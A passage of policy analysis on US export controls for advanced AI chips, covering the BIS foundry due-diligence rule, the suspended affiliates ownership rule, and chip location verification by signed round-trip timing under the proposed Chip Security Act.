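The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies to front-end fabricators, which build circuits on silicon wafers, and to outside companies that package and test the chips, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains. If one of these companies exports a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, BIS presumes that the chip is a listed data-centre chip. The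 exporter must show that it isn't one or follow the licence rules for AI chips.

An exporter could originally do this by showing that BIS had approved or authorised the chip's designer. It could also have an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The transistor count is a useful test because a packager can check it without knowing the buyer's plans.

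Enforcement has been uneven. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a deadline that the rule had set for that month. A member of the House of Representatives has since asked the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways a designer can overcome the presumption if it is in a country for which AI chips require a licence, a group that now includes Singapore and Malaysia. The location of the parent company's headquarters can matter too. 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a Korean electronics newspaper, describes this as a sharp cut to the fast track through approved packagers. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries.

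The rule makes foundries find out who is behind a design. It doesn't cover chips that Chinese foundries make without American involvement, or what happens to chips after an honest designer sells them. The main objection is that it burdens honest newcomers. A Singaporean start-up with a modest camera chip may now have to wait for a licence that a larger American competitor doesn't need, and Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers could lose the start-up's order.

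### The affiliates rule

Companies on the Entity List have often been able to buy through unlisted subsidiaries. The affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together hold 50% or more, directly or through other companies. If one listed company owns 30% of a distributor and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the distributor is covered. If the distributor owns half of another company, that company is covered too.

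The affiliates rule would add little for H100s, because suppliers already need a licence to provide them to any buyer with a Chinese ultimate parent. It would matter more for the unlisted cluster software. A supplier can now generally send this software without a licence to a listed company's separate subsidiary if it has no reason to think the parent will get it. Under the affiliates rule, the supplier would need a licence for the subsidiary whenever it would need one for the parent.

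The rule was in force for about six weeks. As soon as it took effect, Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips used in cars, came under American restrictions because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 after a truce in the trade dispute with China (Federal Register, 2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027, when it will return unless BIS acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. On 9 November, China also extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports.

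A 50% ownership rule makes exporters uncover links that a search of the Entity List by name would miss. It does not cover a company in which listed firms hold 49%, or one that a listed firm controls through a loyal director who owns the shares. Exporters object that BIS is better equipped to do this research, and some Chinese data providers have restricted foreign access to corporate records since 2023. BIS could answer much of this objection by publishing the subsidiaries it knows about and keeping the 50% rule for the rest.

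Because of the truce, companies will not spend much on tracing ownership for a rule that negotiators may suspend again in two months.

### Checking where a chip is

None of these checks reveals whether a server has stayed where the buyer said it would. Location verification could. A server at a known address sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can go faster, so the greatest possible distance is

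distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It therefore can't be in Shanghai or even on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a reply from a chip in the next building.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism would have to be able to show whether someone had diverted the chips. As of 18 November, Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence bill, and a final text was expected in December.

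The committee's version would let the department choose a mechanism other than network location checks, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows the date can borrow servers or move them. Rehman is right, and the department could require this in its regulations without waiting for Congress. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long. A year is a long time in this market, and chips sold in the meantime might never have the feature.

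Nvidia has argued that building tracking or shut-off controls into chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. Foreign buyers do worry about this, and China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20. The objection is strong against a remote off switch, but weaker against a signed reply that reveals only a rough distance. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Voluntary software helps honest data centres prove where their chips are, but it can't catch smugglers, because they wouldn't install it.

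Location verification would have made the alleged server smuggling through Malaysia much harder to hide. It would not reveal the rental in the Singapore deal, because all 1,000 chips would respond from Singapore within a few milliseconds while the researchers using them were in Shanghai.
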